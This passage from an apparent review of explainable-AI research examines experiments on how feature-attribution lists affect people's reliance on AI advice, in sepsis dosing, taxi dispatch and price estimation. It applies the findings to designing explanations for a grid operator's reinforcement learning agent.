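The shifts are absolute differences from the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without any added information. The AI's advice changed both doses significantly, with or without the features. Adding the features made little difference, because 5 ml/h is small compared with standard deviations of 83 and 60. The features also did not noticeably slow the doctors down.

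These figures measure how much the advice changed prescriptions, in either direction, but not whether it improved them. Even if a feature list helped doctors accept good doses and refuse bad ones, the average shift could stay the same.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups with similar readings and suggests the same doses for everyone in a group. The five features listed were those on which the patient came closest to the group's average, so they were also not attributions for the dose. If heart rate averaged 95 in every group, for example, it would have no effect on which group a patient joins, and therefore none on the dose. Its Shapley value with marginal draws would be zero, but it would still head the list for a patient whose heart rate is exactly 95.

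This may be why several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment is good evidence that a list of typical features adds little to the influence of a suggested dose, but a list of real attributions might have had more influence, or less.

Doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. Asking grid operators whether they find three-feature explanations helpful would therefore be a poor substitute for observing their decisions.

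### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

A more realistic experiment tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. Thirty-eight physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite, with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed both drugs, saw the AI's advice on a large screen and could then revise their prescriptions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the physicians looked. Because both papers describe the same experiment, they are not independent evidence.

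The researchers wrote the advice themselves. For each physician, it recommended safe doses for four patients and extreme over- or underdoses for two. The screen showed four explanations at once: the five top-ranked features, a sentence on how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, and the three most influential training examples.

The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues' abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice, which also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. By the stricter count, the physicians would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The figure for safe advice also matters, because a physician who stopped every recommendation would catch all the dangerous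 doses but make the AI useless.

Physicians' eyes came to rest on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. The average for an explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect one reliably. The physicians also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after seeing unsafe advice, so there was little sign that they were investigating the problem.

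The experiment leaves open whether explanations can help people catch bad advice. For each patient, the explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so reading them carefully could not have revealed the danger. Attributions for a policy's chosen action would normally change with the action. The experiment also had no group without explanations, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough for physicians to recognise from medical knowledge alone. Similarly, a grid operator could spot an agent's mistake in switching off a capacitor bank while voltages are sagging without seeing a list of features.

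The physicians rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but these ratings did not correlate with how much attention the physicians gave the explanations. Opinions did not match behaviour in the dosing experiment either.

People may also trust advice more just because it comes with an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine, by Shafti and others, in which explanations increased the influence of AI advice, but good explanations increased it no more than poor ones. If operators behave the same way, a top-three list could encourage over-reliance (following advice even when it is wrong), whichever features it contains. This effect does not always occur, since the five features in the dosing experiment did not increase the AI's influence.

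### Typical features and unusual ones

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared typical features with unusual ones. The researchers asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis cases, three of them with help from an AI display. One display named up to three features on which the patient most resembled 100 similar patients, and the features on which the patient differed from them most. The underlying model finds similar past patients and is not a reinforcement learning agent.

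The unusual features influenced some physicians, but the researchers saw no sign that the typical ones influenced anyone. One patient had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason not to give much fluid, although her latest heart scan showed no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this history flagged as unusual spent longer looking for other signs and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without an AI display decided to give her more than a litre.

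Nobody knows whether more fluid was the better choice, and the 10 to 12 decisions made with this display are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the result fits Tim Miller's conclusion that people look for abnormal causes. It may also help explain why the list in the dosing experiment, which ranked features by how typical they were, had so little effect.

A top-three list could flag unusual readings with a short note, such as "the voltage at Bus 17 is lower than in 99 per cent of recorded states". An operator would then know that the reading influenced the agent and is worth checking.

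Naming a possible treatment also seemed to affect physicians' thinking. For a patient who had probably received too much fluid, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no display. The comparison group is small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that showing the agent's second-choice action could be as useful as adding a fourth feature.

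In an earlier study of sepsis advice, Sivaraman and others distinguished clinicians who ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it, or negotiated with it by taking up some parts and rejecting or adjusting others. In the 2026 study, several physicians agreed that a patient might need an extra vasopressor but wanted to see how she responded to fluid first. A grid operator might likewise agree with switching on a bank but prefer to wait ten minutes. An experiment that records only whether people follow advice would miss this kind of partial agreement.

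### Six features, a map and arrows

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a short list as part of a larger display. Twenty-eight participants played a taxi driver in a city of 20 by 20 squares. A neural network used 20 features to forecast the number of pick-up requests in each square. A reinforcement learning agent then used the forecasts and the positions of free taxis to recommend a move.

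The ADESSE display has three parts. A list gives the six features that contributed most to the forecast for a selected square. A coloured map compares taxi demand with supply. Arrows show the agent's preferred move from every square, and are darker where the choice matters more. Each participant played 12 steps with this display and 12 with a set of five LIME maps. Half started with ADESSE and half with the LIME maps.

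| Measure | ADESSE | LIME maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose a move | 38.78 | 52.82 | 0.0070 |
| Average total reward | 98.18 | 90.18 | 0.0796 |

Participants decided 27 per cent faster with ADESSE. The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds. Participants also rated ADESSE higher on all seven statements about satisfaction. The gain in reward was not statistically significant at the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set, so it could be due to chance.

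These results don't show whether six features is a good number, because the two displays differed in almost every way. ADESSE's had a list, a combined map and arrows, while the LIME display had five separate maps. They also used different attribution methods and explained different parts of the system. ADESSE's list explains the forecast, and the LIME maps explain the recommended move.

The list was also a small part of the display. According to Schleibaum and colleagues, an ADESSE explanation for a grid of this size has about 840 elements. The map and the arrows each have one element per square, 800 in total, and the lists make up the other 40 or so. Participants had to select a square to see its list, and the paper does not report how often they did. They may have been faster simply because they could follow the arrows.

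The researchers recorded how often participants followed the advice but did not report the result, so the higher reward could have come from following the agent more often or from better choices about when to ignore it. Participants agreed more strongly that ADESSE let them know how reliable the agent was, but the game contained no deliberately bad advice, and nothing tested whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. To isolate the effect of list length, the experiment would need to keep the map and arrows the same and vary only the number of features listed, for example one, three, six or all 20.

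### Two features or eight

Larger experiments have varied the number of features in much simpler models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices. In the first three, participants got help from a linear model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its inputs and predicted price. Both models predicted the same rounded price for each of the ten typical apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

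In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. They were most accurate when the model had two features and they could see the weights. The second experiment, which cut prices to a tenth to suit people unfamiliar with New York, gave the same result.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights departed from their model's predictions as much as those who saw the eight-feature model without weights. A third experiment measured how far people revised their earlier estimates towards the model's prediction and again found no significant difference between these groups.

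The results for mistakes are more worrying for anyone who wants to show operators how an agent works. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted participants from the odd combination of rooms. In their fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual layout. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. This disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model.

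Both remedies could work on the grid. A program could warn the operator when the current state is unlike those in the agent's training, or ask the operator which action they would take before it shows the agent's choice. Neither remedy depends on the length of the list. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on whether people caught mistakes, so they used only the two-feature model in their last experiment.

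Showing eight features together with their weights seemed to be too much for participants. In both of the first two experiments, this display led to the worst guesses about the model, the largest departures from its predictions and the least accurate price estimates. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

However, these experiments do not support cutting 37 attributions to three. The two-feature display described a model that used only two features, so it left nothing out. Every version also showed all eight facts about each apartment. A top-three list looks just as simple, but the policy it describes may depend on many more features. In the invented grid decision, a reader who added only the three listed attributions to the baseline would predict a probability of 0.39, but the agent's probability was 0.85.

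One way to close this gap is to change the model so that it fits the list. *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop* (Lomuscio, Bajardi and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods for this. For each case, one method keeps the K features with the largest SHAP values and replaces the others with neutral values. It then trains a new model on the altered data. Across four small datasets, the two methods made explanations more compact but lost some accuracy.

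For a grid controller, the program would still need all 37 readings and the original policy to decide which readings to keep. An operator would also need to know that the new policy performs as well as the old one, and accuracy on recorded decisions cannot show that.

### What extra length costs the reader

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* measured the effect of explanation length more directly, using rules written by hand. Participants read what a supposed machine learning system had learned about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Each rule took one line, and the explanations had two, five or ten lines. The invented setting prevented people from relying on what they already knew.

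Each extra line in the explanation added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so they took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. The paper's text is inconsistent with its table on whether this effect was statistically significant for both food and medicine. People also rated longer explanations as harder to use, by about 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale. Length had no significant effect on accuracy.

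An extra eight seconds would hardly matter to an engineer reviewing a decision the next day, but it might during an alarm. The accuracy result may not apply to an alarm either, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. Any difficulty was therefore likely to appear as extra time, and an operator without that time might make more mistakes instead. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 128 of the 300 people recruited for the comparison of lengths.

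Each additional concept slowed people down by about six seconds, as much as five or six additional lines did. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the explanation defined concepts separately and then referred to them by name than when it spelled them out in each rule. Shortening a list by grouping its entries therefore may not make it faster to read. The label "voltages at the end of the main line" may save an operator time, but one like "voltage group 4" could take longer to read than the entries it replaces.

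In the comparison of lengths, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a recommendation would still hold after one fact changed than to work out what the system would recommend. They also made more mistakes. An operator faces the same kind of question when wondering whether the agent would still switch on a bank if one voltage recovered, which is another reason to rerun the policy instead of inferring the answer from a list.

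### Choosing features to suit the reader

A display can also select features by what the reader considers relevant, not just by the size of their attributions. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried this with people judging whether reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. The researchers collected opinions about which words mattered in a small sample of reviews. A second model used these opinions to predict which words a reader would find relevant in other reviews, and the display gave those words priority.

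In one experiment (118 participants), people supplied the opinions themselves, either by choosing words freely or by criticising the AI's explanation. In the other (161 participants), the opinions came from a panel of similar people. The researchers found evidence that selective explanations improved decisions and reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong. Participants also felt they understood the model better. Supplying their own opinions made the AI seem more useful to participants but increased their workload. The researchers attribute some of the benefits to contributing in this way.

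Over-reliance may have dropped because wrong predictions often rest on irrelevant words. Once the display makes these words less prominent, readers see little support for the prediction and become suspicious. This works for reviews because almost anyone can read the text and judge it independently. A grid operator may not be able to work out the best switching action from 33 voltages.

On the grid, selecting features by relevance could hide a fault in the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent switches on a bank mainly because of a tap changer position that should have no bearing on the decision. An engineer would consider that feature irrelevant, so the display would play down the one entry that reveals the problem. Lai and colleagues recognise a similar problem, that people rarely explain themselves to help others find flaws in their reasoning. A safer display would put familiar features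 first but always include any large attribution, with a note if engineers would not expect it.

The framework also allows a program to select features by how abnormal they are or by whether someone can change them. Selecting by abnormality matches what physicians responded to in the sepsis cases. An operator deciding what to do next may find features they can change, such as a tap changer's position, more useful than features they can't, such as yesterday's weather. Each criterion would produce a different top three from the same 37 attributions, so an experiment that varies only the number of features could miss a larger effect from how they are selected.

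### Testing the number of features on operators

A direct test would show operators the same grid decisions with one, three, five, ten or all 37 attributions. Some decisions would need to be wrong in ways the attributions could reveal, such as a response to a faulty sensor at Bus 17. If all the bad decisions were obvious from the action alone, as in the bedside simulation, the length of the list could make little difference. The test should count the correct decisions that operators stop as well as the bad ones they let through.

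An experiment comparing list lengths would have to be much larger than the sepsis simulation. Suppose operators catch 83 per cent of bad decisions with one list length and 90 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experiment would need about 370 bad decisions for each length, even if the judgements were independent. Festor and colleagues had 76 in total. Experienced operators are scarce, so a practical experiment might compare only two displays: three features alone, and the same three with a line giving the remainder.
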